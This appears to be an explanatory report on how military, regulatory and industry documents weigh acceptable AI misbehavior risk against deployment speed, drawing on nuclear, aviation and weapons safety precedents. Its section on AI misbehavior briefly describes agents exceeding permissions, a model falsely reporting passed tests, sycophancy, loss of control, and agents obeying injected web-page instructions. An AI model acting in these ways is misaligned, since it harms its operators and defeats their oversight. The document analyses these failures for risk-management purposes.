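# How Official Documents State Acceptable Risk of AI Misbehavior Against Speed of Deployment

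## What it means to state an acceptable risk

Every organization that deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes some risk that the system will do harm its operators never intended. Waiting for a safer system has drawbacks too. Armed forces, regulators and AI companies publish documents on how they mean to balance the two. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told senior Pentagon leaders and commanders in a strategy memo to accept a trade-off: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and operators intend.

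Suppose one of those officials runs a program to field an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. In testing, the agent deletes the wrong file once in 500 tasks. The official can field it on Monday or spend another month bringing the rate down. The memo's sentence supports fielding it on Monday, but gives no error rate at which the official should wait instead. The term "imperfect alignment" covers one wrong deletion in 500 tasks or one in five, and it also covers far more serious errors, such as firing a missile at an ambulance.

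The sentence is still useful. Officials tend to get blamed for an error they let through but seldom for the months they lost, so a superior who thinks delay is the greater danger has good reason to tell them so plainly. The trade-off it states is also easy to reuse in other documents. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a later strategy for running AI on warships and with Marine Corps units adopts the same trade-off.

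### Probability, severity and exposure

*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for hazards in military equipment, uses nearly the same definition, combining the severity of a mishap with the probability that it will happen.

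A probability means little until someone adds a unit of exposure, such as an hour, a task or a year. The Department of the Navy's *Risk Management Guide* (2026) builds this into the definition, where risk is the likelihood and impact of an event "within a specific time horizon". For a single kind of failure the arithmetic is short:

expected harm = number of exposures × probability of failure per exposure × harm per failure

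An agent that makes a damaging error once in 10,000 tasks will make about one every 200 days if a single clerk gives it 50 tasks a day. If three million people, the number of civilian and military personnel whom the Department of War wants to equip with AI models, each give it one task a day, it will make about 300 damaging errors daily. A limit on errors per task would treat both cases the same, but a limit on errors per day could permit the first and forbid the second. The Pentagon's safety standard addresses this problem by describing each probability level both for a single item and for a whole fleet. A "remote" mishap, for example, is unlikely in the life of one item, but people can reasonably expect it to occur across a fleet.

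Multiplying probability by severity also hides the difference between many small losses and one large one. A thousand errors that cost $1,000 each have the same expected loss as one error that costs $1 million, but few people would treat them alike, especially if the single error killed someone. Many organizations therefore keep probability and severity separate in a risk matrix, a table that ranks risks by class of severity and class of probability. The Navy's guide says to put impact first when setting priorities, because likelihood can be the more subjective measurement.

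### A school bus in the snow

Risk tolerance is an organization's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", in NIST's phrase. For example, a school district has to decide on winter mornings whether to run its buses. Canceling means losing a day of lessons and leaving parents without child care, so the district accepts some chance of a crash. If its risk tolerance were zero, it would never run the buses in winter. NIST warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, since some failures will happen anyway and the effort uses up scarce resources.

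The district's willingness to accept some risk is too vague to decide whether buses should run on a given morning, so it writes down a test: buses run only if it expects fewer than one injury in a million trips. A stated test for whether a risk is low enough to proceed is called an acceptance criterion. Snow tires, gritted roads and a slower timetable all reduce the risk. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk, which the district compares with its criterion.

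The transport manager may send the buses out if the residual risk is within the criterion. If the risk is higher, only the superintendent may approve it, with a signature, which makes the superintendent the acceptance authority, the named official who may accept that level of residual risk. If one bus is still waiting for its snow tires on the morning of final exams, written permission to run it without them for a day is a waiver. A superintendent who accepts a risk has, at least on paper, examined it and taken responsibility for it, whereas someone who waives a requirement may never have estimated the danger it was meant to reduce. The Department of War's 2026 memo orders a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from statute.

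Estimates of residual risk deserve some suspicion because they assume that controls work. The Department of the Navy has its staff assess every risk twice, first as if the controls were missing or broken and then as if they worked as intended. The difference between the two results shows how much the controls are expected to reduce the risk. For AI systems, assuming that controls work as intended is often optimistic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven developers, even though all the models had safety measures meant to stop such attacks.

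American official sources also disagree on what makes a risk acceptable. NIST's glossary entry *Acceptable Risk* applies the term to residual risk within a tolerance the organization has defined, so a risk can be too high even if everyone has approved it. The Department of Defense's safety standard calls a risk acceptable when the appropriate authority "is willing to accept" it without additional mitigation, and this definition alone sets no upper limit on the risk.

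The Pentagon's approach does have the merit of assigning each decision to a specific official. According to a briefing archived by NDIA, an American defense-industry association, the program manager signs for low and medium risks, an official at the level of program executive officer signs for serious ones, and the acquisition executive of the service or agency signs for high ones. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally agree.

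### What counts as AI misbehavior

AI misbehavior means harmful or unauthorized action by an AI system that its operator did not intend, whether the cause is a malfunction, an error or misaligned goals. Such actions vary greatly in severity.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as a weapon engaging the wrong target. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the 2012 version's list of causes, which includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and unanticipated battlefield situations. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found that the later directive repeats such a list. The department classifies failures by outcome, so a missile hitting the wrong ship counts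 as a failure whether a programmer, a sailor or the enemy caused it. The 2012 list does not mention a system that pursues a goal its operators never gave it, although the words "not limited to" leave room for one.

An agent may exceed its permissions. For example, an operator might let it read a payroll database and later find that it has also changed an entry. Even if the change was correct, it counts as misbehavior because nobody authorized it, and because the agent may do the same to a more important entry.

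A model may deceive its user, for instance by reporting that software passed its tests when the model never ran them. Ordinary training can produce milder forms of deception. Ziosi and colleagues explain that optimizing a model for human approval can make it pander to users at the expense of the truth.

Finally, people may lose control of a system, so that they can no longer correct it or shut it down. This could be more severe than any of the other cases, and its probability is the hardest to estimate, since Ziosi and colleagues find no relevant historical data. An official can still place loss of control in a risk matrix, but the probability class will be a judgment based on very little evidence.

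Deliberate misuse differs from misbehavior because the system does what its user wants, as when it helps someone make a nerve agent. To estimate the risk of misuse, an analyst needs to know how many people would try, what resources they have and how much the model would help them. For misbehavior, the analyst needs to know how often the system goes wrong, at which tasks, and whether anybody would catch it in time. Many company documents still apply the same thresholds to both. This is partly reasonable, because a skill such as breaking into computers is dangerous both in a criminal's hands and in an agent that oversteps its instructions, and one test can detect it. Safeguards are less transferable, since screening customers may stop the criminal but not an agent already working inside a trusted customer's network.

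Some cases are borderline. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. The attacker acted maliciously, but the operator did not intend the result, so it is misbehavior by the definition used here. The 2012 directive treats a weapon misdirected by a decoy the same way.

### Four forms of statement

Official statements of how much of this an organization will put up with come in four forms.

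- A numerical limit sets a rate. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.
- A qualitative ranking sorts risks into named classes. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, a hazard that could kill someone and has a "remote" probability ranks as "serious".
- A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards. A developer might promise tighter security for any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.
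- A speed-first clause ranks the risk of delay above the risk of misbehavior and quantifies neither. The sentence in the 2026 memo is one.

A numerical limit is the easiest to check in principle, but checking it can require a lot of testing. If a tester runs an agent through *n* independent tasks and sees no failure, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and those tasks must resemble the real work. NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

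Rankings require less evidence, but their meaning varies from one table to another. The Pentagon's safety standard rates a possible death with a "remote" probability as "serious". A table for workplace hazards that the Department of the Navy reprints in its guide rates a possible death that is "unlikely to occur in time" as "minor". Each scale may suit its purpose, but a reader who sees only the word "minor" in a report cannot tell what the assessor meant. The safety standard partly addresses this by requiring programs to document any numerical definitions of probability they use.

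A capability threshold is like a rule that cancels school buses at six inches of snow. The school district might well prefer such a rule to its crash rate, because anyone with a ruler can apply it and nobody has to wait for a crash. But snow depth is only a proxy for danger, and six inches on a flat, gritted road may be safer than a film of ice on a hill. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI developers, that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the conditions that determine how likely it is. For misbehavior, what a model can do also differs from what it tends to do. Two models may be equally capable of deceiving a user while one does so far more often.

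A speed-first clause compares the total danger of delay with the total danger of misalignment. The official with the file-deleting agent only has to decide whether to test it for another month, which is worthwhile if the errors prevented would do more harm than the delay. That can be true even if slowness is the greater danger across the whole department. The official could work out a tolerable error rate from estimates of the harm done by a month's delay and by a wrong deletion, but the memo provides neither estimate.

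### Three questions for any such document

One test of a stated risk limit is whether an outsider could tell that it was breached. An auditor, a legislator, a customer or, where the records are secret, an inspector with the right clearance would need to know the limit, the unit of exposure and a count of what happened. The school district's limit of one injury in a million trips passes easily if the district publishes its number of accidents and trips. Much official language fails. The Department of Defense requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two inspectors could watch the same operator approve a strike in four seconds and disagree about whether that was appropriate. A speed-first clause also fails because it sets no limit.

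A useful statement of acceptable risk names the office that may accept risk above the limit, and that office should be able to refuse. If the person who signs for the risk is also responsible for the delivery date, the signature may not add much protection. This is one reason to send larger risks to more senior officials, as the Pentagon's safety policy does, and to require the users' representative to concur.

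NIST's guidance on unacceptable risks is the strictest quoted here. It says development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk sufficiently. Under the Navy's guide, a risk owner who cannot reduce the exposure to an acceptable level must tell a higher authority and make sure that the authority understands the consequences. If another organization owns the risk, the affected unit must keep protecting itself in the meantime, by ceasing operations if necessary. Officials who accept a risk while buying equipment must formally tell the people who will use the equipment. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, if experience after fielding shows that a hazard is worse than estimated, the appropriate authority must review the new figure and sign again to accept the revised risk.

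## Before AI: numerical risk limits in nuclear power, aviation and weapons

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, published an article in *Science* that compared the risks of technology with the risks people already ran. He looked up how often various activities killed people and compared those rates with the benefits. The question he was trying to answer became known as "how safe is safe enough?" According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, nobody in the 1960s had an established method for answering it.

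He separated voluntary risks, such as rock climbing, from involuntary ones, such as those a power station imposes on its neighbors. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. A power company therefore can't defend its reactor by pointing out that climbers take bigger risks. A weakness of the method is that people may have put up with a risk only because nobody told them about it, as happened to many workers who breathed asbestos dust.

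*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes Starr's view that in a democracy, experts measure risks and society decides which ones to accept. Starr had worked on the Hiroshima bomb and did not oppose dangerous technology, but he considered it a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision themselves. Even adding up harm involves a value judgment. One person disabled for a year and 365 people disabled for a day each lose the same total number of days, but many people would consider the year-long disability worse, and measurement cannot settle whether they are right.

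### American reactors

Since 1954 US law has required nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection", a phrase Congress left undefined. For two decades regulators made pessimistic assumptions about severe accidents and required several barriers against a release of radiation, but they did not quantify the remaining risk. They had no method for calculating it until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025.

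After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety pressed for numerical goals. Its 1980 proposal gave each risk two numbers, a limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal to aim for. The committee also wanted large accidents to count for more than their death toll, so it raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that caused 100 early deaths would count as about 250.

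In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical safety goals for nuclear power plants. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If the risk of prompt death from other accidents is taken as 5 in 10,000 a year, the first goal works out to 5 in 10 million a year. With a cancer death rate of about 2 in 1,000 a year, the second works out to about 2 in a million a year.

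Nobody can check rates that low by counting deaths around power stations, so NRC staff also use a figure for an earlier event, damage to the reactor core, which should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. A second target is that the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten core accidents. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the core-damage figure would average about one core-damage accident a century.

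A substitute figure can fail to match the risk it stands for. The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radiation should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff spent years trying to define a large release, then found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. In 1993 the NRC allowed them to stop.

The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. In 1990, the commissioners told their staff to use them to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998). The NRC also ruled that year that the calculations were too uncertain to decide whether a plant gets a license, so an applicant has to satisfy detailed regulations instead.

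They also restrain the regulator. To impose a requirement beyond adequate protection on an existing reactor, the NRC must show a substantial gain in safety and a benefit that justifies the cost. A measure that cuts the frequency of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 a year clearly qualifies as substantial. A plant owner therefore has grounds to object to a requirement that would improve safety only slightly.

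The NRC had good reason to keep accident risk calculations out of licensing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same reactor design and owner. Analysts originally calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, but after recalculation the ratio fell to two. If the NRC had based licensing on these calculations, a change in the analysis could have determined whether one of the plants stayed open.

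### Tolerable risk in Britain

In 1986 a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised in 1992, distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is".

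HSE sorts risks into three bands. An unacceptable risk rules out the activity in all but exceptional circumstances. An operator may run a tolerable risk only after reducing it as far as reasonably practicable. If a risk is broadly acceptable, the operator need not spend more on reducing it, as long as the existing precautions stay in place.

| Annual risk of death | What it marks | HSE's reason |
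|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should bear | About the highest risk that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Ten times stricter than for workers, and close to the risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | An inquiry had proposed it for Hinkley Point, and new stations could meet it |
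| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable band | About the risk of electrocution at home |

HSE also estimated that five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a 1 in 100 risk of death each year. Dividing that risk by Starr's ratio of 1,000 gives 1 in 100,000 a year, which happens to equal the benchmark for new nuclear stations.

Most arguments are about the middle band and what "reasonably practicable" means. A court ruling quoted in HSE's guidance requires the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

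Suppose 1,000 people live beside a plant and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of being killed by it. Over 30 years, that is 0.6 expected deaths. A filter that halves the risk would prevent 0.3 deaths, and if society values preventing a death at £2 million, the filter is worth £600,000. If it cost £1 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British rule, the owner would probably have to buy it anyway, though not if it cost £50 million. HSE expects owners to spend proportionately more as a risk approaches the limit of tolerability.

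A nuclear operator has a strong reason to comply because it cannot start building without a license. Inspectors can then withhold consent at each important step of construction and start-up. Every reactor shuts down periodically for inspection and may not restart until the inspectors agree. The operator must first write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its intended use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It warns that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what everyone had already decided.

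Critics think the scheme makes nuclear power too slow and expensive. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* criticized an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. This fits Starr's division of labor quite well, since ministers answer to voters. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* quotes the review's proposal to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. Under that test, the owner in the example might not have to buy the £1 million filter.

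The government is acting on all the recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. But it has been slow to restate the risk limits. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late by September 30, 2026. HSE (2025) is updating its own guidance but does not intend to change the principles of the three-band scheme.

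### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators derived their best-known limit from an accident record and an admitted guess. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, whose rule closely resembles the American one, explains how in its guidance to manufacturers.

1. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes.
2. Failures of aircraft systems, such as flight controls, caused about 10% of these accidents, or one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse.
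3. Nobody can tell whether a design meets that total until engineers have analyzed all its systems together. Regulators wanted a limit for each failure separately, so they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe.
4. They divided the total equally among the 100.

10⁻⁶ accidents per flight hour × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition

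The agency describes the figure of 100 failure conditions as arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended risk even though every system passes.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight hours. One failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, so an engineer would not expect it to happen. All 100 conditions together would cause about nine accidents.

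The limits are looser for less severe failures. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few of the people on board, has a limit of one in 10 million flight hours. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work significantly harder, has a limit of one in 100,000. A manufacturer that rates a failure as major instead of catastrophic can therefore meet the limit with a failure rate 10,000 times higher.

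Testing one aircraft for a billion hours before selling it would take more than 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often components fail and combine the results. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation underestimates the risk if contaminated fluid or a badly written maintenance manual can disable both pumps at once. Regulators guard against some of these shared causes by requiring that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure seems.

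### Military hazards and software

The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, applies similar ideas to all kinds of military equipment. The current version is revision E, issued in 2012 and first amended on September 27, 2023, to add material on harm to civilians. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended version as active. According to a 2024 briefing archived by NDIA, a Pentagon working group was to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it with non-government standards.

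In the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a catastrophic mishap is one that could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost at least $10 million. A critical mishap could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in the hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause someone to miss a day of work or cause at least $100,000 in damage, and anything less severe is negligible. The table below combines these classes with the standard's example probabilities over the life of an item.

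| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

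Officials may accept even the worst combination of severity and probability. If a vehicle has a 1 in 50 chance of killing someone during its life, the risk is rated high, but the service's acquisition executive may still accept it. Less senior officials can accept lower risks. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* states that separate acquisition instructions assign these powers, so the Pentagon can change who signs without changing the table.

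The classes are also broad. A fatal hazard with a probability of 1 in 2,000 gets the same rank as one with a probability of 1 in 900,000. The top severity class has no ceiling, so an accident that kills one mechanic and one that kills 5,000 people are both rated catastrophic. An official who wants to treat them differently has to do so outside the table.

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out by counting failures of other pumps of the same model. Software needs another approach because it fails when an input reaches a mistake that its developers made at the start, so one program's failure history gives little indication of how another will behave. Backups also help less with software. HSE noted in 1992 that programmers who work independently on the same problem sometimes make similar mistakes, so all their versions can fail together.

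The Pentagon therefore grades software by how much control it has and how severe a mishap it could cause. The highest grade covers software that controls dangerous hardware with no chance for a person or another safety device to intervene. The next covers software that leaves time for intervention. Lower grades cover software whose commands need separate confirmation and software that only gives an operator information to weigh.

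The grade determines how rigorously developers must check the software. If the software acts autonomously and could cause a death, they must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If it could contribute to a death only by informing an operator, they may skip the analysis of detailed design and code. If developers skip required work on the most critical software, the acquisition program must treat the resulting risk as high, and the acquisition executive decides whether to accept it.

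This is a sensible response to ignorance, but it produces evidence that developers took care, not a failure rate. Two programs can go through identical checks and differ greatly in how often they fail. The approach also depends on people learning about a system from its design and code. They can learn much less about a neural network this way, because most of its behavior comes from numerical weights set during training.

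### Accidental nuclear detonation

The Pentagon adopted strict numerical risk limits for nuclear weapons. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming sequence. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Other bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

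In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the armed forces with the weapons laboratories, set limits that engineers still call the Walske criteria:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed 1 in a million for each weapon in each accident.
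- If the conventional explosive inside the weapon goes off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in a million.

The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time. If each had been exactly at the limit for normal conditions, the chance of any such detonation over their lifetimes would have been about 3 in 100,000.

Engineers could not check this by testing a million bombs in aircraft fires, so those at Sandia designed the weapons' parts to fail in a safe order. A strong link blocks electrical power from the detonators until it receives a specific signal. A weak link is a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and engineers make it break permanently at a temperature the strong link can survive. In a fire, the weak link breaks first, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the strong link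 fails. Engineers still need evidence about temperatures and materials to support this argument, but they can get it from laboratory tests.

Older weapons stayed in service without these devices for many years. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer and later a vice president there, campaigned from the 1970s for the government to refit or retire them. In 1990, twenty-two years after Walske set the criteria, the defense secretary ordered one type of nuclear missile off the bombers kept ready for takeoff, over concern about fire. The criteria were clear enough, but they set no date by which older weapons had to meet them or leave service.

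### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, on the 25th shuttle flight, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought it was that a shuttle would be lost. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, and managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman remarked that at the managers' lowest figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

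Experience with rockets supported the engineers. A range safety officer, whose job included protecting the public from failed launches, had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 earlier flights, or 1 in 24. Allowing for better technology and the special care taken with crewed flights, the officer lowered the estimated failure rate to about 1 in 100. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

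Feynman found a NASA document that explained the managers' optimism. They had assumed the shuttle was as safe as NASA needed it to be. In the document, NASA claimed that past failure rates did not apply to crewed flights, for which the probability of success was necessarily very close to one.

The Challenger accident began with the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded them on several earlier flights. The designers had intended no erosion, but managers grew more comfortable with it after each safe return. When gas had burned a third of the way through one ring, NASA described the result as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load does not have a safety factor of three.

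In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on further shuttle flights because of the O-rings. The constraint could have stopped the Challenger launch, but the manager of the booster project waived it for one flight after another. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The people who could allow the launch were under pressure to keep to the schedule, and nobody independent of the program had to agree.

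NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the joint and, on the commission's advice, set up a safety office that was outside the shuttle program and reported to the head of the agency.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had to meet a much more exact limit with the 737 MAX, an updated version of an older airliner. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In the safety analysis, Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Under that rating, the limit was one such activation per 100,000 flight hours, and Boeing could let the software rely on a single sensor.

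The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within about four seconds, which was in line with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of the assumption did not reproduce the stall warning and conflicting alerts that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

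A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered its MCAS software. The FAA sent pilots new instructions. Its analysts estimated that if nobody fixed the software, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. It had some grounds for doing so, since an estimated fifteen accidents over several decades, in a fleet that would grow to thousands of aircraft, implied a small risk in the few months before the repair. But the estimate relied on the same kind of assumption about pilots that had just proved wrong. On March 10, 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

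China grounded the aircraft the next day, and other countries followed. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13 and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors, limit how often it could activate, and leave pilots enough control to override it. Grounding worked without agreement on the true accident rate because the FAA could forbid flights until Boeing satisfied the agency.

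Before the crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. Delegation lets an agency with limited staff certify complicated aircraft, and the employees often know the systems best. But the person checking an assumption may work for the company that benefits from it. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS to the FAA, and gave the agency the power to approve or reject each employee who acts for it.

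## 2012 to 2024: military directives describe acceptable failure in words

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon's nuclear engineers had worked for decades with numerical limits on accidental detonation, and its general safety standard gave example probabilities for mishaps of all kinds. Without giving a failure rate, the directive instructs designers to "minimize" failures and to leave people "appropriate" levels of judgment. Over the next twelve years American, British and NATO officials wrote most of their rules for military AI in similar language.

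### Directive 3000.09

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, even when an operator is watching and can stop it. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if its operator picks the target and the missile only has to find it.

The failure the Pentagon most wanted to prevent was an "unintended engagement", which it defined in 2012 as a use of force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not intend to target. The definition includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning more than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Human Rights Watch (2013), which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, counted the Pentagon's open recognition of such failures among the policy's strengths.

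Designers must build each weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack in the time its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator. When programmers change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work.

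Outside a few exempt categories, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 version, the undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the undersecretary for research in the first and the undersecretary for acquisition in the second. If they refuse, the instruction is "Do not develop or field the system." A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, its targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures can require a new review.

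Some weapons skip the senior review and go through ordinary acquisition and testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets
- since 2023, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same restriction on targets
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, against equipment

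The exemption for defensive weapons is practical, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But the directive also excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and every system that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. If the military sent an AI agent into an enemy's network and the agent spread to a hospital's computers, Directive 3000.09 would not apply.

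The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version defines urgency or sets a date when a waiver expires. In 2012 the three reviewing officials could request a waiver, and the wording suggests they had to do so together. Under the 2023 version, any one of them can. The 2012 version also barred the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause does not, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to get a legal review of every such weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the defense authorization law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

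### New wording in 2023

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, approved the revised directive on January 25, 2023. In the 2012 version, testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while in the 2023 version they provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is more realistic, because no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But the directive doesn't specify a confidence level or a failure rate. An engineer would normally give both, for example 95% confidence that the weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

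The Department of Defense also added that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A ship's gun could avoid any risk of hitting friendly aircraft by never firing, but then it couldn't stop a missile.

The directive doesn't define "acceptable levels". If the gun fired on a friendly aircraft once in 2,000 test engagements, one official could decide that the risk was acceptable and another could demand a further year of work, and both would be following the directive.

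Some of the changes were stricter. Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewers must verify that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures, and that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly. The new definition of an unintended engagement no longer requires the use of force to cause damage, so a shot at the wrong vehicle counts even if it misses. Counting misses as well as hits would give anyone estimating a failure rate more data.

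One rule from 2012 was precise enough to test, even though it contained no numbers. It barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from selecting new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. A tester could jam the radio link and check whether the weapon selected a new target. The 2023 version drops this rule, though a weapon designed to pick its own targets when the link fails would count as autonomous and would generally need the senior review.

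### Principles for all military AI

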